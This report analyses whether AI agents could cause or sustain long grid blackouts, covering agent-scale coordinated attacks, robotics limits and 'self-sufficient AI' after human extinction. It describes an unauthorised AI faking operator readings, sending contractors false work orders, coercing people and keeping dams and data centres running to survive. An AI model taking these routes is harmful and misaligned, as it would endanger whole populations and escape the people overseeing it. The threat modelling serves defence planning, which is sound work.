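Other analyses are less reassuring. According to CFR, a US foreign policy think tank, the insurance market Lloyd's once described a scenario in which attackers could cause a widespread blackout by disabling just 10% of the generators they targeted. Such an attack could fail against most of its targets and still succeed. But the scenario concerns starting a blackout, while GovAI's threshold also requires keeping tens of millions of people without power for a week. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, an older assessment from the US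 government's audit office, concluded that cyberattacks could cause widespread outages but that their likely scale was uncertain.

GovAI argues that AI developers should not build costly precautions around the $100 billion scenario. An AI that enabled low-skilled people to carry out such an attack would probably create worse dangers in other fields first. The most capable governments may already be able to carry out such an attack without AI's help, and outside an active conflict they have good reason to fear retaliation. GovAI thinks $10 billion attacks are qualitatively easier and might be a more useful basis for deciding when developers should act.

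This reasoning applies to people who misuse AI, but it is weaker for an AI acting on its own, because a threat of retaliation would do little to deter a system with no country or population to protect. Such a system would have a different reason to avoid causing a long blackout: it would run in data centres that need electricity, and their backup generators would need more fuel after a few days.

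### Could many agents solve the coordination problem?

If the main obstacle is coordinating skilled work on many targets, a large number of AI agents might remove it. Each copy of a model has the same skills and works all day. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 100 successful runs would cost $16,800 and could happen at the same time. A human team would need hundreds of rare specialists to attack 100 networks at once.

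Russia's experience in Ukraine suggests that this labour matters. The Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues that cyber operations need a very high tempo to influence a war of that size, and that Russia could apparently sustain one for weeks at most. It attributes this to inadequate cyber capacity, weaknesses in Russia's other institutions, and exceptional efforts by Ukraine and its partners to defend themselves. AI agents could relieve the shortage of capacity, but they would help less with poor planning by the people in charge and would not weaken the defence.

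How much the agents' failures matter depends on how many targets the attack needs. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79% of its runs in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. If an attacker needed to succeed at 30 particular sites, and each had an independent 79% chance, the chance of succeeding at all of them would be:

0.79³⁰ ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000

If any three of the 30 were enough, as in the Lloyd's scenario, success would be almost certain. Real sites have defenders and many controllers, so 79% is probably much too high, but the contrast would remain with a lower figure. How much coordination matters therefore depends on whether a few failures can bring down a region, which varies with the grid and its condition on the day.

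An attacker would also need to know which combinations of failures matter. GPT-5.5 was poor at this when Mylonas and colleagues tested it, and an agent attacking a real grid would usually have less information because it would lack the operator's model of the network. Newer models may do better, but running more copies of an agent that chooses badly will not make it choose well.

Attacking more sites also gives defenders more chances to notice. If each of 100 intrusions had a 2% chance of discovery before the attack, the chance that someone would discover at least one is:

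1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If one utility discovers a coordinated attack, that stops the whole attack only if the other utilities receive the warning and act on it. In an older analysis, CFR described American efforts to share such warnings across the industry as in their infancy. A fast, trusted warning system could therefore do more against a coordinated attack than better protection at any one plant. It would work particularly well against copies of a single AI, because they are likely to behave alike and a defence that works against one may work against the rest.

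Defenders can also use AI. Booz Allen says its countermeasures cut the success of autonomous attackers by more than 95% in its own tests. The company sells these countermeasures and may not have tested them against the most determined attackers. Still, if they worked half as well in practice, an attacker would need many more targets and run a greater risk of discovery.

Many agents would ease the shortage of skilled labour, which is a large part of the problem GovAI describes, but they would not solve the rest of it. AISI could test this by building a range with several different utilities, security staff who share warnings and crews who restore equipment. The present ranges measure whether a model can get through one network, not whether it can coordinate attacks across several.

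### Starting a blackout and staying in control

Sustained control takes much more ability than disruption. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, a third of the runs that disturbed a process for five seconds failed to hold it in the required state for 30 seconds. The controllers continually pushed the process back toward normal, and some had protective functions that activated when the temperature or level went too high. To maintain an abnormal state, an agent had to keep overcoming controls designed to prevent that state.

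The difference in difficulty between causing disruption and taking control is greater on a power grid. An attacker needs to succeed only once to disconnect customers, but an AI that wanted to take over the grid and keep it running for its own purposes would have to do all the work of a control room. No one has yet shown that current agents can do that for a week. The AI would also have to do it while the owners tried to shut it out, and without the crews and telephone calls that authorised operators depend on.

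A week-long blackout falls between these two. The attacker doesn't have to run anything, but must either damage equipment that takes more than a week to replace or keep undoing the operators' repairs. Each new interference gives the operators another chance to find and close the attacker's route in. The owners can also disconnect the control network from the outside world and accept slower operation for a while.

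An AI might avoid this contest by altering what operators see, which could let it influence how they run the plant without openly taking control. The Booz Allen model recognised that it could make screens show false readings, but Eurasia Review stresses that it did not deceive any real operator this way. Deceiving a grid's control room for long would be difficult because neighbouring operators measure the same power flows from their own side, frequency is the same across the whole interconnected grid, and customers report outages.

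### Running equipment by hand

Staff who lose their control software can often operate equipment directly. In 2015, the Ukrainian companies restored power within hours by sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand, although the computer systems took much longer to repair. This worked because the equipment was simple enough to run without the software and the companies still had people who knew how to use it.

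Manual operation also blocks further remote commands, because a breaker or motor that a crew has switched to local control no longer receives orders from the network. The setting that stopped a motor from starting in Booz Allen's laboratory also blocked remote commands. However capable an AI is, it cannot override a physical switch, though it might persuade a person to turn the switch back.

Recovery time depends on how many sites the attacker reached. Suppose a utility has 20 crews, and each needs an hour to travel to a substation, check it and close the breakers. The crews could restore 100 substations in five hours. If the attack affected 1,000, they would need 50 hours, or longer with breaks for sleep. This is one reason why the number of targets matters so much in GovAI's analysis, and why it would be hard to keep a region without power for a week by attacking breakers alone.

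Crews can't restore power through a wrecked transformer by closing a breaker, and a replacement for a large transformer can take more than a year to arrive. Engineers may also be unable to trust their records after an intrusion. They would have to check relay settings before restoring power, because a setting the intruder changed might let a fault destroy equipment. A few altered settings could therefore delay recovery at many sites.

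Running a whole grid by hand is much harder than restoring it. Dispatchers can telephone power stations with new output targets, and governors still respond to frequency without instructions. But without automatic generation control or state estimation, dispatchers would have to leave larger safety margins and might have to cut off some customers. A small water utility can manage for longer, because staff can start pumps and turn valves by hand and a full tank gives them time, but it still needs enough staff to be at the pumps day and night.

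Automation gradually weakens this defence. Staff lose practice, a utility that delegates control to an AI may employ fewer operators, and new equipment may have no manual controls. Keeping manual operation as a fallback means paying for training and staff that seem unnecessary in an ordinary year. After Zero Energy, the NCSC advised organisations to make sure they can isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running. For a utility, that means practising without its usual software.

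### The thresholds that developers use

AI companies have set capability thresholds for cyberattacks, at which they promise to add safeguards or restrict a model. These thresholds mostly describe skill at breaking into computers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, rates a model's cyber ability as Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With tools but no human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems.
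- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from beginning to end.

OpenAI now rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, according to Diario TI. The Zero Energy results are consistent with the second condition, since the models received only an objective and worked out their own approach. The results do not prove it, because the network was simulated and nobody was defending it.

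Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 set one of its thresholds at a model that could cut the cost of a high-impact cyberattack to a tenth or less. This threshold roughly matches how AI seems to be helping attackers so far, by saving them time and expertise. Anthropic's 2025 policy had no formal cyber threshold but committed the company to investigating the risk.

None of these thresholds corresponds to a particular amount of damage to infrastructure. A model could reach OpenAI's Critical level without having operated an industrial controller. GPT-5.5, which is older than Claude Mythos Preview and did worse on AISI's ranges, already disrupted most of the simulated processes that Zhou and colleagues gave it. A developer that adopted GovAI's $10 billion figure would need to judge whether its model could help someone do that much harm. Tests on single networks aren't enough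 to determine this, because the harm depends heavily on how many sites an attacker can affect at once and how quickly people restore them.

A developer's threshold also protects infrastructure only while the developer controls who uses the model and how. Haigh expects that during 2027 the abilities the Astra models showed on Zero Energy will reach open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra would not stop attackers from using those models, so utilities would have to rely on their own defences.

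## Which work needs hands, and how much of it can robots do?

An AI in charge of a control room could keep a grid running only until something failed that software can't fix. If it had been given control, it could send the utility's usual crews. An AI acting without permission would have to use robots or get people to do the work by paying, persuading or deceiving them. If no people were left, robots would have to do all the work.

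### What crews do and where machines already help

The table lists the main physical jobs on a grid and a water system, and how far robots and remotely operated machines have taken them over.

| Work | Use of robots | What the machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting lines and substations | Commercial | Drones photograph lines, and wheeled or four-legged robots patrol some substations | Check doubtful findings and open up equipment |
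| Clearing vegetation | Experimental | Software picks out risky trees from aerial images | Drive the saws and mowers, and cut by hand near live lines |
| Repairing lines | Commercial for a few tasks | Remotely controlled arms hold live wires or attach connections while a crew stands by | Set poles, join broken wires and repair storm damage |
| Replacing large transformers | None | Small submersible robots can inspect the inside of a transformer, but they don't replace it | Transport it, lift it, fill it with oil, connect it and test it |
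| Handling fuel | Commercial | Pipelines, conveyors and remotely operated refuelling machines move fuel, and driverless trucks work at some mines | Clear blockages and maintain the machines |
| Repairing water pipes | Commercial for inspection and relining | Camera robots crawl through sewers, and remotely controlled cutters reopen side connections after relining | Dig up and replace burst mains |

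Robots have got furthest with inspection because a drone only has to carry a camera to the right place, and it can retake a bad photograph. Repairing a line is harder because it means gripping and joining objects that are different every time. A factory robot may handle the same part in the same position thousands of times a day, whereas a repair crew may arrive after a storm to find a broken pole, a tree and tangled wires in the mud.

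Machines are usually strong enough for the work. Cranes, for example, can lift large transformers weighing hundreds of tonnes. But a utility replaces few of these transformers, and each site is different, so there is little reason to design a robot for the job. The same is true of many rare repairs. A general-purpose robot that could learn new tasks cheaply would change this, because one machine could do hundreds of different jobs.

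People steer many of the machines in the table. An AI could in principle steer them through the same controls if it could judge what to do from the camera images.

### How a robot turns an instruction into movement

Traditional industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. Most research on general-purpose robots now uses vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into motor commands. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model from the US robotics company Physical Intelligence.

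The lockout relay that someone must reset by hand after a transformer fault makes a useful hypothetical example. A robot running a model like π0.7 would go through these steps:

1. The model receives recent images from the robot's cameras, the positions of its joints and the instruction "reset the relay".
2. A planning model chooses the next small step, such as "open the cabinet door".
3. An image generator draws what the cameras should see once the door is open. The picture can show details that the words leave out, such as how to grip the handle.
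4. The model produces a short sequence of joint movements. The robot carries out some of them, takes new images and repeats the process.

π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Around 4 billion belong to a network that had already learned from images and text, which helps the robot recognise a handle it has never seen. Another 860 million belong to a smaller network that generates the movements.

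The model learns mainly by imitation. Its training examples include people steering robots by remote control, videos of people doing chores, and earlier robots' attempts, including failures. Training adjusts the model to make this quantity as large as possible, on average, over the robot examples:

log π(a | o, C)

Here a is the movement the robot made, o is what it had just observed, and C is the context, including the instruction. π is the probability the model gives to that movement. The model learns to assign high probability to the recorded movements in the situations where they occurred.

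This causes trouble when the examples differ. If some demonstrators lift a cup by the handle and others by the rim, a badly trained model may aim between the two and miss. Ai and colleagues therefore labelled examples with their speed, their quality on a scale of 1 to 5, and any mistakes. The model could then learn from clumsy attempts without copying them when someone asked for the best quality. In laundry-folding tests, adding lower-quality examples improved the model trained with these labels but could worsen the one trained without them.

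### How well robots do unfamiliar jobs

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time at tasks from its training, according to Ai and colleagues. On new tasks, or familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them, its success rate was 60 to 80%. The researchers can't be sure how new the tasks were, because the training data is so large that it may contain something similar.

The robot could do short jobs, such as scooping rice into a cooker, without specific training. It couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer from a single request, because that job was too complex, with several stages that can take five minutes in all. It could do such jobs when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then used recordings of these instructions to train a planning model, and the robot did about as well without the person. A utility might one day teach a robot a new repair in a similar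 way, without steering its arms through every movement.

A repair usually combines many such tasks. If a robot had to complete ten in a row, with a 90% chance of success at each and no way to correct mistakes, it would finish the whole job 35% of the time. If the chance were 80%, it would finish 11% of the time.

Tests by other researchers show how uneven these abilities are. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that π0.5, an older model from the same company, had an average success rate of 24% on simulated tasks that were not in its training. Even among familiar tasks, it took meat off a grill every time but never fitted a ring onto a square peg. Fitting parts together precisely is a large part of repair work.

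Training on the specific job helps. *LM-X* (2026) compares models on seven real-robot tasks, including precision insertion, after training each on the same demonstrations. The researchers' own model, LM-X, succeeded in 73.5% of attempts on average, and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 in 50.7%. Each task had only 20 attempts, so the results for individual tasks are rough.

Companies also use such models in paid work. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from two customers, Ultra and Weave, which have an interest in presenting their robots well. Ultra's robot packed real warehouse orders for a full shift with 96.4% autonomy, and remote staff took over when it had difficulty. If that figure is a share of working time and the shift lasted eight hours, people were in control for about 17 minutes. If each intervention lasted a minute, the robot worked for a little under half an hour between them.

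Weave's robots fold clothes at a San Francisco laundromat. Including Weave's own data in the model's early training halved interventions per load. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes. That is long for current robots, but many line repairs take hours, and it is unsafe to leave one half finished because the robot has lost track.

### Coding agents that improve robots

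Researchers who train robots spend much of their time resetting objects after each attempt, judging whether the robot succeeded, and adjusting the training. In *ENPIRE* (2026), Xiao, Xie and colleagues from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley gave much of this work to coding agents, which are AI agents that write and run programs.

In the first stage, people provide a few minutes of recordings of successful and failed attempts, and the agent uses them to write a program that tells the two apart. The agent also writes a routine that puts the objects back for the next attempt, and people assess the results. Hard limits keep the robot's movements within a safe area.

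The agent then works alone. It reads research papers, changes the training program or writes control rules itself, runs the robot, and studies the recordings to find what went wrong. Agents working this way developed robot controllers that reached 99% success on tasks such as putting pins into holes 4 millimetres wide and cutting a zip tie.

That 99% success rate allows the robot up to eight retries. If the attempts were independent, a robot with only a 40% chance of success on each would also reach 99%. Xiao and colleagues point out that they are not, because the robot continues from its previous failure, and argue that recovering from mistakes is a valuable skill. That skill is useful when a pin misses its hole, but less so with a live wire, which a robot must not drop even once.

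Real equipment was also harder than simulation. All three agents tested learned to push a T-shaped block into position in a simulator, but with simple control rules, two of them failed on the real robot. Increasing the number of robots from one to eight, each with its own agent, cut the time to master the block task from about five hours to two. However, the agents' computing use rose faster than the number of robots, and each robot spent more time idle.

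In *Import AI 463*, his AI research newsletter, Clark notes that more complicated tasks would probably still need people to score attempts and reset the scene. This is a serious limit for infrastructure. A utility could let robots practise joining wires on a dead line in a training yard and measure each joint's strength with a gauge, but something would have to take down the joined wire and hang a broken one before every attempt.

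### Brains or bodies?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots are not very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main problem is probably that the software can't make good use of existing robot bodies. She thinks software was also the main problem for self-driving cars.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, places more importance on the body. The human hand has many touch sensors and can move very precisely. A human body can work for decades, while the prototype robot Lee imagines costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a battery and needs repair after a few days.

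The roboticist Rodney Brooks has made a similar argument about touch. According to Clara Collier, who interviewed Cotra and Lee, he argues that robots lack the sensors to record the signals people rely on when they handle objects, so developers have no such data to train a model on. Collier also gives a common reply, that robots may not need to copy human touch. Self-driving cars, for example, have cameras that are worse than human eyes in some ways, but they also use radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

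The best evidence for Cotra's view comes from tests that change a robot's software but not its hardware. In the *LM-X* tests, one robot's average success rate over three tasks was 33% with GR00T and 85% with LM-X. The agents that Xiao and colleagues tested also improved performance without changing the hardware. In both cases, the robot could do more than the earlier software had achieved with it.

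A comparison by Ai and colleagues gives some support to Lee. They asked ten experienced operators to fold shirts by steering a pair of large industrial arms. The operators averaged 375 hours of remote-control practice, but neither they nor π0.7 had folded shirts with those arms before. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and π0.7 80%, so having people control the arms instead of the model made almost no difference.

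People hardly ever fail to fold a shirt by hand, so the remaining 20% must come from the arms, the remote controls or the operators' lack of practice with them. Practice would probably have helped the operators and might have helped the model too. Still, the result suggests that a smarter model would not remove every limit on what a robot can do.

A utility could run a similar test by having an experienced line worker practise steering a robot and then use it to repair a line. If the worker succeeded, the robot's hardware would be good enough and the utility could wait for better software. If not, it would need a better robot, however capable AI became. The remotely controlled arms that already hold live wires pass this test for heavy, simple tasks, but joining a damaged wire takes finer control.

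These experiments last minutes or hours, so none of them measures durability. Lee's best evidence on that is Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver food along pavements. He saw them work well six years earlier and expected them to spread quickly, but they are still not everywhere. He suspects the causes are the engineering needed to make them reliable, the labour of maintaining them and low profits. A robot that repairs power lines would work in harsher conditions than a delivery robot.

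Lee also acknowledges that low cost and high reliability could make up for a robot's clumsiness, because people could redesign other machines to suit it, for example by fitting bigger knobs. A utility could do this in new substations by using connectors that a simple gripper can hold. But much of its existing equipment would stay in service for decades, and crews would have to fit the new parts.

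### How many robots would it take?

Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Other estimates for the same period range from about 19,100 in TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) to nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC, reported in 聯合新聞網's *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台*. Counterpoint's count passed 38,000 by the end of September, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

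Few of these robots do industrial work. In the first half of the year, more than 60% went to entertainment, research and producing training data, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, according to Counterpoint Research. TechNode reported that more than 70% had "industrial and commercial" uses. Both figures may be right if "commercial" includes renting out robots to perform. A Counterpoint analyst quoted by IT之家 in December described factory and warehouse use as still at the proof-of-concept stage.

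These numbers are large enough to compare with a workforce. The United States has roughly 120,000 electrical line workers. At 2,000 hours a year each, they supply 240 million hours of work. Suppose a robot could do everything they do at half the speed, and was available 60% of the time, day and night. The work one robot does in a year, measured in human hours, would be:

8,760 hours × 0.6 × 0.5 = 2,628 hours

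Replacing all the line workers would then take about 91,000 robots (240 million ÷ 2,628). That is fewer than the number of workers because robots can also work at night. The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Speed compared with a person | Share of the time available | Robots needed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 365,000 |
| 25% | 60% | 183,000 |
| 50% | 60% | 91,000 |
| 100% | 90% | 30,000 |

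At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, the world's factories would ship 91,000 humanoids in about 17 months, so the main obstacle for this one occupation is what the robots can do rather than how many there are. A humanoid that greets visitors at a theme park can't repair a power line, even slowly.

Averages also understate the work on the busiest days. After a hurricane, a region may need many times its usual number of crews. Robots sent to help would need trucks, tools and a way to charge where the power was out.

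### Robots that repair robots

Robots themselves break down. Suppose a robot runs for m hours on average between failures, and each repair takes r hours of work by other robots. Every hour of running then creates r/m hours of repair work, so a fleet that repairs itself keeps this share of its time for other jobs:

1 − r/m

The table shows the result when a repair takes eight robot-hours, and how many robots the fleet would need to replace the line workers.

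| Running time between failures | Share of time left for other work | Robots needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 0% | No number is enough |
| 10 hours | 20% | 457,000 |
| 24 hours | 67% | 137,000 |
| 168 hours (one week) | 95% | 96,000 |
| 1,000 hours | 99% | 92,000 |

If each robot fails more often than once every eight hours, a fleet of any size can't keep up with its own repairs. Above that point, the first improvements in reliability matter most. Raising the time between failures from 10 hours to 24 more than triples the share of time robots have for other work, while raising it from one week to six adds only about 4 percentage points to that share.

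Lee argues that a robot that had to return to the factory every week would not be economically viable. By this formula, the fleet would lose only 5% of its time to weekly failures. However, the formula includes labour but not the cost of parts. If 96,000 robots each failed every 168 hours of running, they would need about 3 million repairs a year. Many of those repairs would use a new motor, sensor or battery, which someone would have to make and deliver.

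The formula also assumes that robots can do every repair. Replacing a worn motor in a robot's elbow takes the kind of precise fitting that current models often fail at. If robots could do four repairs in five, people would do the other 600,000 a year. A person working twice as fast as a robot would need four hours for each, so the work would occupy about 1,200 technicians, a small number for a country's power industry. Without any people, broken robots would accumulate until the fleet stopped working.

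### People directed by an AI

An AI that understood the work but lacked robots could direct people instead. Cotra and Lee discuss workers who wear cameras and earpieces so that an AI can see what they see and tell them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He hopes, though, that people would refuse to live that way.

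In an ordinary utility, a dispatcher already tells a crew which breaker to open, and the crew reports back. An AI dispatcher could do the same by telephone and use a camera to give more detailed help. Delegating control of a grid to an AI therefore doesn't require better robots.

Detailed instructions can make up for a lack of knowledge more easily than a lack of practice. Someone with little training could probably read a gauge, reset a lockout relay or replace a circuit board with spoken instructions for each step. But apprentice line workers in the United States usually train for three or four years, and they spend much of that time climbing, handling insulated tools and working safely near live equipment. If the AI mistook a live wire for a dead one, a novice might not notice the error in time.

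Remote workers can also help when a robot can't do part of a job. Ultra's figure may mean that a robot needs help for 3.6% of its working time. If so, one person could look after about 28 robots, provided their requests were evenly spaced. In practice they would not be, because a storm would put many robots in unfamiliar situations at once, and most would have to wait for help.

Cotra suggests that thousands of people might be enough to support a largely automated AI economy, with robots doing most of the physical work. Lee thinks it would take far more people, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered around the world. If a robot in a Chilean mine gets stuck, someone has to be there. Power grids have the same problem, because their substations and poles are just as scattered.

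An AI without permission would also need people to cooperate. It might send a contractor a false work order in the utility's name. If the contractor called the control room to confirm the order, the staff could discover the intrusion and warn every crew. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. She worries about a time when an AI needs only hundreds or thousands, because it might then find enough of them through coercion or willing support.

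## Is superintelligence needed to keep infrastructure running without people?

If no people were left, AI systems and their machines would have to do all the work that control rooms, repair crews, factories and mines do now. This would not necessarily require superintelligence, since people do that work today. But people have bodies, long experience of their jobs, and colleagues who keep everything else working while they learn.

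### What self-sufficient AI means

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Such a population would have to do more than keep the power on. It could grow for a while by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. After that, it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, and build new data centres and power stations.

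Whether AI meets the definition depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. AI might be able to direct robots to build a power station while companies still used human builders. If everyone then died, the AI might not be able to make enough robots before its electricity failed. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical obstacles would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years after the technology was ready.

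She is interested in the idea because AI might kill everyone, and an AI that did so before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. AI Impacts, a research group, makes the same argument but limits it to an AI with long-term goals, since an AI without them might not care about surviving.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three milestones for the automation of any sector of the economy:

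- **Adequacy:** machines can produce something without people, however little.
- **Parity:** removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy:** removing the people would increase output.

In her example of farming, tractors and harvesters have greatly increased yields, but they would stand idle if nobody could do farm work, so farming has not reached even adequacy. Chess, by contrast, has reached supremacy, because a person who joins a chess computer's team can only slow it down.

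Electricity supply, like farming, depends far more on people than on AI. Relays, governors and dispatch software do much of the moment-to-moment work, but output would fall to almost nothing within days if the people left. Removing the AI would make little difference, because most of that software is conventional. For parity, removing the AI would have to reduce output more than removing the people. A grid that produced 60% of its usual output without people and 40% without AI would be past that point.

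Involving people in running a power grid has some drawbacks. For example, owners switch off lines so that crews can work on them safely, which might not be necessary for robots. Electricity supply would reach supremacy when such drawbacks outweighed everything that people still contributed.

Any standard for adequate supply has to specify how long the supply must last. A hydroelectric plant might run for weeks after its staff left, but electricity supply would be adequate only if machines could keep it going after the stored fuel and spare parts ran out.

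The electricity sector could reach adequacy while people in other industries still made its transformers, but a self-sufficient AI population would need adequacy in every industry it relied on at the same time. Cotra therefore groups chips, chip factories and power plants together as "AI production".

### How long a grid would run if people left

Una's 2004 column, *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, estimates how long North American power plants would run with nobody in them. Una had spent many months in power-plant control rooms and consulted nuclear operators and gas pipeline experts. The first four rows of the table come from this column.

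| Part of the grid | What would probably fail first | When |
|---|---|---|
| Coal plants | An alarm goes unanswered, or coal stops reaching the burners | 12 to 18 hours |
| Gas plants | Pipelines lose pressure | 1 to 3 days |
| Nuclear plants | A fault needs an operator's response | A few days to a week |
| Hydroelectric plants | A component breaks | Days or weeks |
| Solar panels | The inverters that connect them switch off when the grid fails | When the grid fails, although the panels last for decades |
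| Large transformers | Insulation wears out, or a fault destroys the windings | Years to decades |

Without people, coal plants would be among the first to stop, even though they keep weeks of fuel on site. Bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which carries it to bunkers inside the plant. The bunkers hold enough for about 8 to 24 hours at full output, but a plant could begin to lose power after two to four hours. An operator also has to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average.

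Once enough plants had stopped, relays would disconnect more lines and generators, and the failure would spread. Una guessed that scattered blackouts would begin within 4 to 6 hours and that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also gives fuel-burning plants 24 hours or less, followed by a cascade of failures. A reactor that could otherwise have run for a week would probably shut down on the first day because it would have no working grid to supply.

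These are informed guesses, and the mix of fuels has changed since Una wrote, when coal supplied 51% of US electricity. Gas was forecast to supply about 39% in 2026, based on 1.704 trillion kilowatt-hours from gas (Argus Media, 2026) and a total of almost 4.39 trillion (US Energy Information Administration, *Short-Term Energy Outlook*, 2026). Gas turbines need less attention than coal plants, and Una once worked at a plant where they ran almost unattended for three days at a time. But most gas plants store little or no fuel, so they depend on pipelines that also need power and maintenance.

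The water supply would soon fail too. National Geographic reports that San Diego's sewage pumps backed up after less than 12 hours without power during a regional blackout. With no residents, losing water would matter mainly where power stations and data centres used it for cooling.

### What an AI in the control rooms could change

Una's estimate assumes that nobody is in charge. An AI that already ran the control rooms could respond to alarms and adjust the output of power plants. With some warning, it could also cut off areas that no longer needed power and divide the grid into small islands, so that one failure did not bring down the rest. Una expected human operators to take these steps if staff disappeared gradually.

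The AI would then face a series of physical deadlines. Coal plants would need driverless bulldozers within hours and new coal within months. US stockpiles stood at 97 million tons in September 2026, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). They would last about 75 days at the rate EIA gave for mid-2025, 1.3 million tons a day, or 150 days if the plants ran at half output. After that, the plants would depend on working mines and railways.

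Nuclear plants would give the AI more time. American reactors typically refuel every 18 to 24 months, according to EIA's *Status of U.S. Nuclear Outages*. If their schedules are spread evenly, about half of them would need new fuel within 9 to 12 months. Refueling took an average of 32 days in 2019 (EIA, 2019), with many specialists on site. Canada's reactors are designed to be refueled while running, so they would need attention within days. Even after a reactor shuts down, its fuel keeps producing heat, and pumps have to keep cooling it.

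Hydroelectric dams would be the most useful power plants to an AI with few robots because they need no fuel deliveries and have relatively few controls. They supply roughly 6% of US electricity, an average of about 30 gigawatts, which could run thirty data centres of one gigawatt each.

An AI population without people would have no homes, shops or hospitals to supply. It could abandon most of the grid and protect a few dams, solar farms, data centres and factories. Keeping itself running would therefore be a smaller task than running today's infrastructure without people, although the AIs would still need industries to replace worn-out parts.

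Large transformers, for example, would be hard to replace. Pereira (2026), in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, says that manufacturers make an average of about 1.3 large transformers per design, so one can rarely replace another. The largest weigh about 400 tons. American buyers now wait more than 160 weeks for a transformer, according to Balaraman (2026), in *US power companies face long waits for transformers amid data center surge*. Part of that wait is a queue behind other customers, who would no longer exist, but the factories would still have to operate.

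An AI could rely on existing power transformers while it learned to make new ones. If 1% failed each year and none were replaced, 82% would still be working after 20 years. Its chips might need replacing sooner. AI Impacts estimates that AI processors last about five to seven years, though others think carefully cooled chips could last for decades. The AI could also run fewer copies of itself and keep the unused chips as spares.

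### The argument from human ability

People of ordinary ability mine coal, refuel reactors and build electrical transformers, so an AI of human ability could do the same work if it had enough copies, bodies, knowledge and access. This is the main argument that superintelligence is not needed, and each part of it needs checking.

This work depends on millions of specialists, each of whom spent years learning one part of it. To replace them, the AI would need to be about as good as a skilled worker in every trade, which is still short of superintelligence. That level of skill includes learning on the job and remembering things over long periods, and Cotra says that AI agents still lag behind people at both.

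Running enough copies of the AI is probably the easiest requirement to meet. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first AI able to do whatever a remote worker can would be enough to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. The copies would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. But they would all need electricity, so if the grid began to fail, fewer of them could run when the most repairs were needed.

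The argument is much weaker for physical work, because robots can't yet do most repairs. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that stories about an explosion in AI capabilities usually assume that powerful AI will solve robotics, without specifying which problems it would have to solve. The robots would also have to exist before the people left, or the AI would need working factories to build them afterward.

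Access would be easier than in a cyberattack because nobody would be resisting. If the owners had already delegated control to the AI, it would have most of the passwords. It would still need robots to open locked cabinets and operate old equipment that has no remote controls.

The argument doesn't account for how quickly an AI would have to take over. Human ability might be enough to run an industry that is already going but not enough to restart one quickly. Today's workers took over from experienced colleagues while other people kept the power on and delivered parts. An AI that had gradually taken over these jobs could be in the same position. An AI that lost all its human workers in a day would have to learn thousands of unfamiliar jobs while the equipment was failing.

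### Knowledge that nobody has written down

In a debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because workers have a great deal of tacit knowledge (skill that nobody has written down), such as the settings that stop a particular machine from going wrong.

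Lee's example is a serious challenge to the argument from human ability. The billions of people in it have human intelligence, good bodies and complete access. They lack only the knowledge, but he still expects them to struggle.

Cotra replies that companies may train AI on this knowledge before any such crisis, because automating chip production would be profitable. She says AI companies already want TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, to add capacity faster than it is. She also suggests that AI might become so good at learning from textbooks and experiments that it could do an unfamiliar job badly at first and then work out how to do it well.

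The first reply is stronger for chips than for the rest of the economy. Lee doubts that staffing limits a chip factory's output, since the routine tasks are probably automated already and the staff are there to fix machines. Companies have even less reason to automate rare jobs. According to Pereira, distribution transformers, the smaller kind that supply streets and buildings, come in more than 80,000 configurations, which makes them hard to mass-produce. Training an AI on chipmaking would not teach it how to build them.

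Part of Lee's point holds even if the second reply is right. Lee thinks billions of people might need decades to restart chip production. An AI that could do it in a year from textbooks would be far better at learning than humanity is. That ability begins to resemble superintelligence, though the AI might be ordinary in other ways. A slower learner could succeed if the existing chips lasted long enough.

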